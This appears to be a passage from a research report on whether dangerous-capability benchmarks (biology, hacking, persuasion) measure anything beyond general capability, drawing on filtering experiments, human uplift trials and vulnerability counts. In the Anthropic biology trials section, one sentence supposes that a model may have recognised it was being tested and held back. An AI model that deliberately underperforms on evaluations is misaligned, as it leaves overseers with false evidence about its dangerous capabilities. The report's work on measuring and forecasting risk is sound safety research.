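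A filter that catches all the hazardous text will also catch useful text, so some loss of neighbouring knowledge is hard to avoid. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that concentrates knowledge of a subject in a reserved set of a model's parameters during training and then erases those parameters. In a test on a model trained on Wikipedia, this method removed more knowledge of biology than filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge, including knowledge of adjacent subjects. So how far a dangerous subject can be separated from its harmless neighbours depends partly on the method, and a failed attempt doesn't prove that they are inseparable.

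### Giving every model the same practice

Newer models may also score higher on a test because they have had more practice with that kind of task. Developers increasingly include question-and-answer material in training, which teaches a model how such tests work even if it never sees the test itself. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied this effect, rather than leaked answers, in 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters.

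They fitted this equation to the scores:

```
score = α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + r
```

C is the compute used in training, c is the value of log C at which scores start to rise above chance, α is how fast they rise after that, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is how much higher newer models score than older ones trained with the same compute.

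That advantage was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a school math test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained every model on the same practice material before testing it, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other exams for MMLU and about 600,000 worked problems for GSM8K. Older models improved far more than newer ones, and the advantage shrank to half a percentage point on both tests, too little to distinguish from zero.

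The same team also created the gap on purpose. They gave practice to a copy of each older model, and the copies beat the originals by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. The gap closed again when all the models received further practice. Changing a test's format also produced a gap. On two other benchmarks, newer models had almost no advantage in the usual format, which hides the answer options, but led by 11 to 12 points when the same questions became multiple choice.

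The newest models can still be better than old ones, because the comparison is between models trained with equal computing, and developers have kept using more. But a rise in scores between generations can come from exam technique. WMDP is a multiple-choice test, so exam technique could explain part of any such rise in its scores. Practice would also raise scores on every other multiple-choice benchmark at once, and an analyst who computed general capability from those benchmarks would count the improvement as general. Some of the common factor in the older correlation studies may therefore be familiarity with exams.

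The filtered model scored lower on WMDP because it lacked knowledge, not exam technique. O'Brien and colleagues further trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing anything that might teach hazardous biology. Both models gained about 2 points on WMDP, and the gap between them stayed just under 10 points.

Practice also affects emergence, in which models score no better than guessing up to a certain size and then improve quickly. Emergence worries forecasters because they can't predict the improvement by extrapolating from flat scores. Among the older models, MMLU scores began to rise at about 1.3 × 10²² training operations, roughly the level of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. After 64,000 practice examples, they began to rise at 5.6 × 10²⁰ operations, about 23 times fewer and the level of a 410-million-parameter model. A linear fit to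 the logarithm of training compute accounted for 63% of the variation in scores before practice and 95% after it.

If small models score at chance on a danger benchmark, practice on harmless tasks in the same format might reveal a trend that their raw scores hide, which could give forecasters earlier warning. This should work best for exams, where technique and knowledge are easy to tell apart. On a hacking benchmark, practice on similar tasks would teach hacking itself, so some of the measured skill would come from the practice.

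### Models that share a base

Few researchers can afford to train a large model twice, but public leaderboards contain thousands of models built from shared base models. After a developer releases a base model, companies and hobbyists fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Versions of the same base model share their size and nearly all their training data, so comparing them holds much of their general capability fixed.

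In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to a leaderboard of 4,576 models and six benchmarks. They identified the base model from which 3,360 of the models were built, then looked for patterns among models that shared a base. Models built from four bases, two Llama and two Qwen, fitted a chain in which general problem-solving influenced instruction-following, which in turn influenced mathematics. General problem-solving depended mostly on the compute used to train the base model, and later training changed it only modestly.

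Jin and colleagues inferred the order of the chain from a statistical analysis of existing models, but they also ran a small experiment. They fine-tuned four base models on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and retested them on all six benchmarks. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Base model | IFEval | Hard mathematics | Average of the other four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
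| Llama-3-8B | +38 | 0 | +1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +17 | +5 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +19 | +3 | −1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +47 | −1 | −2 |

IFEval scores rose by 17 to 47 points, while the average of the four broader tests changed by at most 2. The IFEval gain overstates the improvement in instruction following because Jin and colleagues trained on the test itself. The Qwen models' small gains in mathematics fit the proposed chain, in which instruction following matters more to mathematics for Qwen than for Llama. However, differences of 3 to 5 points from single training runs could also be noise.

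The leaderboard also shows that ordinary fine-tuning, outside any experiment, can raise some scores while lowering others. Qwen2.5-14B scored 36% on IFEval, 29% on hard mathematics and 40% on GPQA's graduate science questions. Its instruction-tuned versions, excluding those specialised in mathematics, averaged 82%, 55% and 32%. A single general index would have averaged these opposite changes together.

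General capability can differ even between models that share a base. The instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B scored 5 to 6 points higher than their bases on BBH, a broad reasoning test that closely tracked Jin and colleagues' general factor, so analysts should still measure general capability in each version. The causal chain is less secure than the fine-tuning results because it assumes that capabilities combine linearly and applies to only four bases. A fifth, Qwen2-7B, had similar patterns of scores but did not fit the chain.

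The leaderboard includes no benchmark for dangerous capabilities, but its design would suit one. If testers ran a hacking benchmark on fifty fine-tuned versions of the same base model, they could see which kinds of fine-tuning raise hacking scores without raising other scores. This would help settle whether recent models' hacking skill is a by-product of training on coding and long tasks.

### Persuasion

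Persuasion is a useful contrast to biology and hacking because researchers can measure the outcome directly, by asking people for their opinions before and after they read a message or talk to a model. Researchers have also varied a model's size and its later training separately in experiments.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, had 24 language models write 720 messages on American political issues and showed them to 25,982 people. Larger models were more persuasive, but with sharply diminishing returns, and the best models of the time were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. The larger models' advantage seemed to come merely from writing coherently and staying on topic. Once a model can do that reliably, further general improvement adds little. A forecaster who extended this trend would have predicted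 slow progress in persuasion.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) then tested conversations instead of single messages, with 76,977 people in Britain. It estimated that a tenfold increase in model size would make a model 1.59 percentage points more persuasive. Two deployed versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.50 points, which the paper attributes to post-training (everything a developer does after the main stage of training). A model would have to be roughly 150 times larger to gain that much from size alone. OpenAI doesn't publish what it changed between the versions, so this comparison isn't a controlled experiment, and the later version may have been better at other things too.

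The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a result that supports the same conclusion, in which specialised post-training let a smaller open model match or outperform a much larger frontier model at persuasion. In such a case the residual would be large and real, and a forecast based on general capability would greatly underestimate the smaller model's persuasive ability.

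By 2026, AI was more persuasive than expert humans in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading models with people who included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for cash prizes. They moved opinions 8.3 points more on a 100-point scale than a conversation about something neutral did, and AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters. In a separate test with real money, AI increased the amount people gave to charity from a £1 bonus by 21 pence, while professional fundraisers increased it by 7 pence.

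An experiment in the same study kept the model, and therefore its general capability, fixed and changed only how fast and how much it could write. AI normally replied within a second, in about 294 words, while debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human speed and length, its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points from roughly 14, and it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. This is a correlation between group averages, so it can't establish on its own that making more claims caused more persuasion, but the experiment supports that explanation.

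No general index measures how many claims a model can fit into a conversation, and both post-training and prompting can raise that number. In the 2025 study, whenever a change in size, training or prompting increased information density, persuasion rose too. A forecast of persuasive ability therefore needs its own measurements. It also needs a definition of the harm, because the effect fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

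### From small models to the frontier

The largest models in the filtering experiments had only 6.9 billion parameters and were weak even for their size. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training their unfiltered model soon after it reached 50% on the standard WMDP biology test, and their training runs still cost $476,000 in total. A frontier model trains on far more data and may work out the missing facts from what remains after filtering, which would shrink the gap between filtered and unfiltered models. Rathi and Radford found that the gap grew with model size, but they tested only models much smaller than those that worry governments.

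These experiments all removed knowledge rather than a skill that a model exercises over many steps. *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. Hacking is probably harder to separate than virology because it draws on programming skill that developers want to keep. Persuasion would be harder still, since arguments appear in almost every kind of text. Results from biology exams are therefore weak evidence about whether a developer could hold back autonomous hacking while improving everything else.

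The experiments also separate capabilities on purpose, but a forecaster needs to know how often they separate in ordinary development, which varies with the training recipe. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering out sexual content and personal data, and leaves detection for specific harms to future versions. Filters like these would leave virology papers in place, so biology scores should keep rising with general capability. Rathi and Radford note that most frontier developers do some basic filtering. But according to O'Brien and colleagues, none of the developers who had mentioned filtering for harmful content by 2025 said precisely what they removed, how much, or how well it worked.

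If a new model scores 10 points below its expected level in virology, the cause could be filtered training data, which may also slow later models, or unlearning, which may not last, or stricter refusals. An outside forecaster would predict a different date for the next threshold depending on the cause, but can't identify the cause from the score alone. A developer could help by using its own training recipe to train a small model on filtered data and an otherwise identical one on unfiltered data, then publishing both sets of scores.

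## Human trials and real-world records: whether scores track danger

If filtering lowers a model's virology score and leaves its other scores unchanged, the developer has removed something specific to virology. This makes the model safer only if virology scores track what people can do with its help, and comparing benchmarks can't establish that. The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which people attempt a task with or without a model. Real-world records, such as counts of newly found software flaws, also provide some evidence.

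### How an uplift trial works

Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task, or a safe proxy for one, with a model's help than without it. In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign volunteers to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Random assignment evens out skill and motivation on average, so a gap between the groups too large to be luck probably comes from the models. The trial has to use a safe proxy, such as growing a harmless virus with techniques that also work for dangerous ones, or writing an attack plan for experts to grade.

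Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend reporting the result as a ratio:

```
uplift = performance with the model / performance without it
```

A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference. Another recommendation is to test the model alone, to see whether the people add anything. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

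The ratio depends heavily on the control group's score. Ho and Berg noticed that Anthropic had set a danger threshold of 5 times the control group's score in a trial where that group, using only the internet, scored 25%. If scores were capped at 100%, the highest possible ratio was 4.

A trial also measures the effect of the whole model, so if volunteers do better, the help could have come from the model's knowledge of virology or from its general ability to plan and explain. Testing whether a danger benchmark measures anything beyond general capability therefore requires trials of several models with different mixes of virology knowledge and general ability.

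### Anthropic's biology trials

Anthropic has come closest to repeating one trial across successive models. Anterola and colleagues compare its results with scores on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), SecureBio's benchmark of laboratory troubleshooting. Vaccaro and colleagues attribute the three ratios below to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 and describe the task as reconstructing a virus.

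| Model | VCT score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | not listed | 1.32 |
| Claude Opus 4 | about 35% | 1.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 38% | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 42% | slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 |

Opus 4.5 fell just short of the 2-fold uplift threshold that Anthropic had set in advance. Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than its predecessor, although it scored higher on the VCT and its time horizon on METR's software tasks was more than twice as long.

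Anterola and colleagues point out that the reversal may be noise, because the samples were small and the estimates had no confidence intervals. Another pair of Anthropic trials, in which volunteers drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, gives some idea of how much noise to expect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's system card reported an uplift of 2.1, but a later card listed 1.5 for the same model. The two trials may have used different grading or control groups, but the gap between their results is four times the gap between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5.

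Two other explanations also fit the published figures. Opus 4.6 may have recognised that it was being tested, as recent models increasingly do, and held back. Or it may have provided no more uplift on this task despite being more capable in general.

### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial in a physical laboratory, which ran from June to August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The volunteers attempted five tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They got no protocols and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI,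 without the usual safety filters.

The main measure was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

This is weak evidence that the models didn't help, because so few people in either group succeeded. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without, a ratio of 2.25, which is inside the interval. Hong and colleagues estimate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

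Other measures suggested a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. They also fitted a statistical model, chosen after seeing the data, to all the tasks. It estimated an uplift of 1.42 on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

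The AI group fell behind only in finishing the DNA assembly, partly because of bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the chat logs and laboratory notebooks and found that only 29 people in the AI group went into the final attempt with the right DNA pieces and the right method. The original analysis had counted 56 as choosing the right pieces, but many of them had also ordered wrong pieces and used them. Twelve people finished the task, which is 41% of the 29 but only 21% of the 56, so clumsy laboratory work was a smaller obstacle than the original count suggested.

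If all 60 people who ordered materials had received correct advice and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Still, choosing the pieces is purely computational, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. The 2025 result may therefore be weak evidence about current models.

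### Help on screen and help at the bench

Trials of computer-based tasks have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The design was looser than in the laboratory trial. Ten novices alternated between having and not having AI in a fixed pattern, and some found benchmark questions posted online.

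The models working alone often did better than the novices who were using them. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, experts average 22% on the VCT, novices with AI 28%, and the latest models alone 55% to 61%. Part of the gap between the novices and the models arises because the latest models are newer than the ones the novices used. But the gap also means that a rising VCT score can reflect ability that novices don't yet know how to use.

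Even with one model, uplift can differ between fields. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. Some plans written with AI had expert-level instructions, but the study confirmed a material uplift only for radiological attacks. General capability was the same in all four fields, so it can't explain the difference. The difference might instead come from a specific strength of the model, the amount of help already available online, or too little statistical power in the other three fields.

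### What biology benchmarks leave out

Ho and Berg reviewed the biology tests of eight AI companies and described two things that sceptics emphasise the tests leave out. One is hands-on skill, such as keeping cells free of contamination, which people learn mostly by doing. The other is access to a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Some tests are also artificial. ProtocolQA, for example, asks a model to find errors that its designers inserted into published protocols, but a real attacker could look up the correct version.

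Ho and Berg thought that sceptics probably overstate the importance of hands-on skill. Jia, Bostock and Mak of SecureBio go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial's results partly support both sides. More than half of the novices without AI learned to culture cells, which many people had expected to depend on personal teaching, but hardly anyone completed the full sequence. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some techniques are easier to copy from a video than from text.

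Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of success at each. Most AI tests cover only the planning and design stages. If an attacker has a 50% chance of getting the planning right and a 1% chance of getting through all the later stages, the chance of a successful attack is 0.5%. A model that makes the planning perfect doubles that to 1%, but better planning advice can't raise it further, even if benchmark scores keep rising. Laboratory robots and AI tools for designing proteins could raise the chance of getting through the later stages, but a virology quiz wouldn't measure that.

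### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

Human trials take months, while new models appear every few weeks. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore propose fitting an equation to past trials that predicts uplift from benchmark scores, and saving new trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift is high. With one general score and one danger score, it would be

```
uplift = a + b × (general capability) + c × (danger score)
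```

If c is clearly above zero, the danger benchmark helps predict what people can do with a model, beyond what general capability predicts.

The few available results give little sign that benchmark scores track danger. A line through the VCT scores and uplift of Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 rises by 0.05 of uplift per percentage point and predicts an uplift of 2.17 for Opus 4.6, above Anthropic's threshold. Opus 4.6 actually provided slightly less uplift than Opus 4.5. Two points are too few for a serious forecast, but there is little other data to add. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public studies of harmful tasks. Four published no ratio, and the other five used different tasks and measures of success.

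Trials can also be matched to the wrong models. Anterola and colleagues list a null result from the research organisation RAND beside GPT-4o, which came out in 2024, but Gupta and colleagues report that RAND's trial used models from the summer of 2023. An equation fitted with that pairing would use the wrong benchmark score for the trial.

More trials would only slowly separate the effect of general capability from that of the danger score, because the two scores rise together. Suppose each new model gains 10 points on both, and uplift rises by 0.2 each time. The data fit equally well if uplift depends only on general capability (b = 0.02, c = 0), only on the danger score (b = 0, c = 0.02), or equally on both (b = c = 0.01). If both scores rise by another 10 points in the next model, all three versions predict that uplift will rise by 0.2. But if a developer filters the training data so that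 general capability rises by 10 points and the danger score doesn't change, they predict increases of 0.2, 0 and 0.1 respectively.

Real scores for general capability and danger aren't perfectly correlated, so enough data could eventually separate their contributions to uplift. Suppose the two scores correlate at 0.86, as in the earlier examples, and together account for 76% of the variation in uplift, with standardised weights of 0.6 for general capability and 0.3 for danger. An analyst would then need trials of about 80 independent models for an 80% chance of detecting the danger score's contribution. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* suggests running a trial every six months. At that rate, with one model per trial, testing 80 models would take 40 years.

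Choosing models whose general and danger scores are uncorrelated would be much faster, since about 21 models would be enough under the same assumptions. A developer could partly separate the two scores by giving filtered and unfiltered versions of the same capable model to separate groups of volunteers. If both groups did equally well, the knowledge removed by filtering, and the benchmark that tests for it, would matter little for that task.

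The equation may still be useful for dates in the meantime, as long as developers keep training models in much the same way.

### From uplift to harm

Even a precise uplift figure doesn't give the probability of an attack. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses historical cases and expert judgement to estimate how uplift would affect risk in one scenario. In that scenario, AI enables an additional 10 in every 100 science and engineering undergraduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and a separate study finds that it also helps with the operational side of an attack. The annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, equivalent to about 10,000 expected deaths a year.

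Other forecasters expect a weaker link between uplift and harm. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents associated a future laboratory result of 5-fold uplift with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. GovAI's estimate associates a sixfold increase in risk with an extra 10 percentage points of success, which is an uplift of only about 2.5-fold if 6.6% of people succeed without AI, as in the 2025 trial. The two estimates cover different events, and GovAI also assumes operational help, but the difference suggests that the step from uplift to harm is at least as uncertain as the step from benchmark scores to uplift.

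Nobody can check either estimate against experience. Anterola and colleagues put the base rate of successful sophisticated biological attacks in the modern era at effectively zero, so there is no record to compare with a forecast. Cybercrime is common, but its total cost is poorly known. They cite an estimate of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, while losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. Nobody could tell from these figures whether AI had raised the true total by a tenth.

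### Software flaws and the money spent finding them

Counts of newly disclosed software flaws are more precise. Epoch AI counted vulnerabilities rated high or critical across 21 notable organisations. The count was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April 2026, when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, and 262% above it in May.

The timing suggests that the new model was much better at finding flaws, as the Cyber ECI suggested it was at exploiting them. But Anthropic also offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search their software, and OpenAI funded a similar programme. The count depends on both:

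```
flaws found = money spent × flaws found per dollar
```

If the 21 organisations spent 3.6 times as much in May as in an average month of 2025, the model could have found no more flaws per dollar than its predecessors. If they spent twice as much, it found 1.8 times as many. Epoch AI's data don't include spending by organisation, so either is possible.

Spending is thus a second confound alongside general capability. Even if an analyst could correct for it, the remaining improvement could come from better general reasoning about code rather than any skill specific to security. The model also caused part of the spending, since Anthropic started the programme because it considered Mythos Preview dangerous. An analyst should include this extra spending when predicting how many flaws companies will have to patch, and correct for it only when estimating how much better the model is at searching.

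A new model may find few vulnerabilities in code that earlier tools have already searched. The maintainers of curl, a widely used library for transferring data, had reportedly used several AI code scanners before they tried Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than the earlier tools.

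This favours the spending explanation, because the large counts elsewhere may have come from less thoroughly searched code. However, curl is among the most heavily audited codebases, so there may be few flaws left for even a better model to find. A fairer test would give an old and a new model the same code and the same budget. The security firm XBOW's comparison of Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6 is closer to that and suggests a real improvement.

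More disclosures don't mean more danger either, because these were flaws that defenders found and could fix. An attacker with the same ability would do harm but would have no reason to report what it found, so the most dangerous discoveries would be missing from the count.

### Dating a threshold from trials and field records

A trial can show whether models had crossed a threshold by the time it ran, if its interval is narrow enough. The 2025 laboratory trial's estimate for a typical task implies roughly a one-in-eight chance that the true uplift was above 2 and almost no chance that it was above 5. Vaccaro and colleagues use an uplift of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that should cause concern. By that standard, the models of mid-2025 were below the threshold for this kind of work. Anthropic used a threshold of 2 in its own trial, and the laboratory trial doesn't settle whether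 models had crossed that one.

A trial's results are already out of date when they are published. Hong and colleagues published six months after their last session, and at the recent rate of 14 ECI points a year, the best models had gained about 7 points in that time. The direction of any bias is also unclear. A trial can overestimate the danger because it gives participants a laboratory that an attacker would have to find, or underestimate it because a determined attacker may work for longer than eight weeks.

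The rise in disclosures in April 2026 shows when companies began searching on a large scale, but models may have been able to do this earlier. Testers can check by running older models on the same unpatched code at the same cost. The startup AISLE did something similar and reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large program, so this doesn't prove that older models could have produced the same results, but it is a reason to suspect that models had part of the ability before April.
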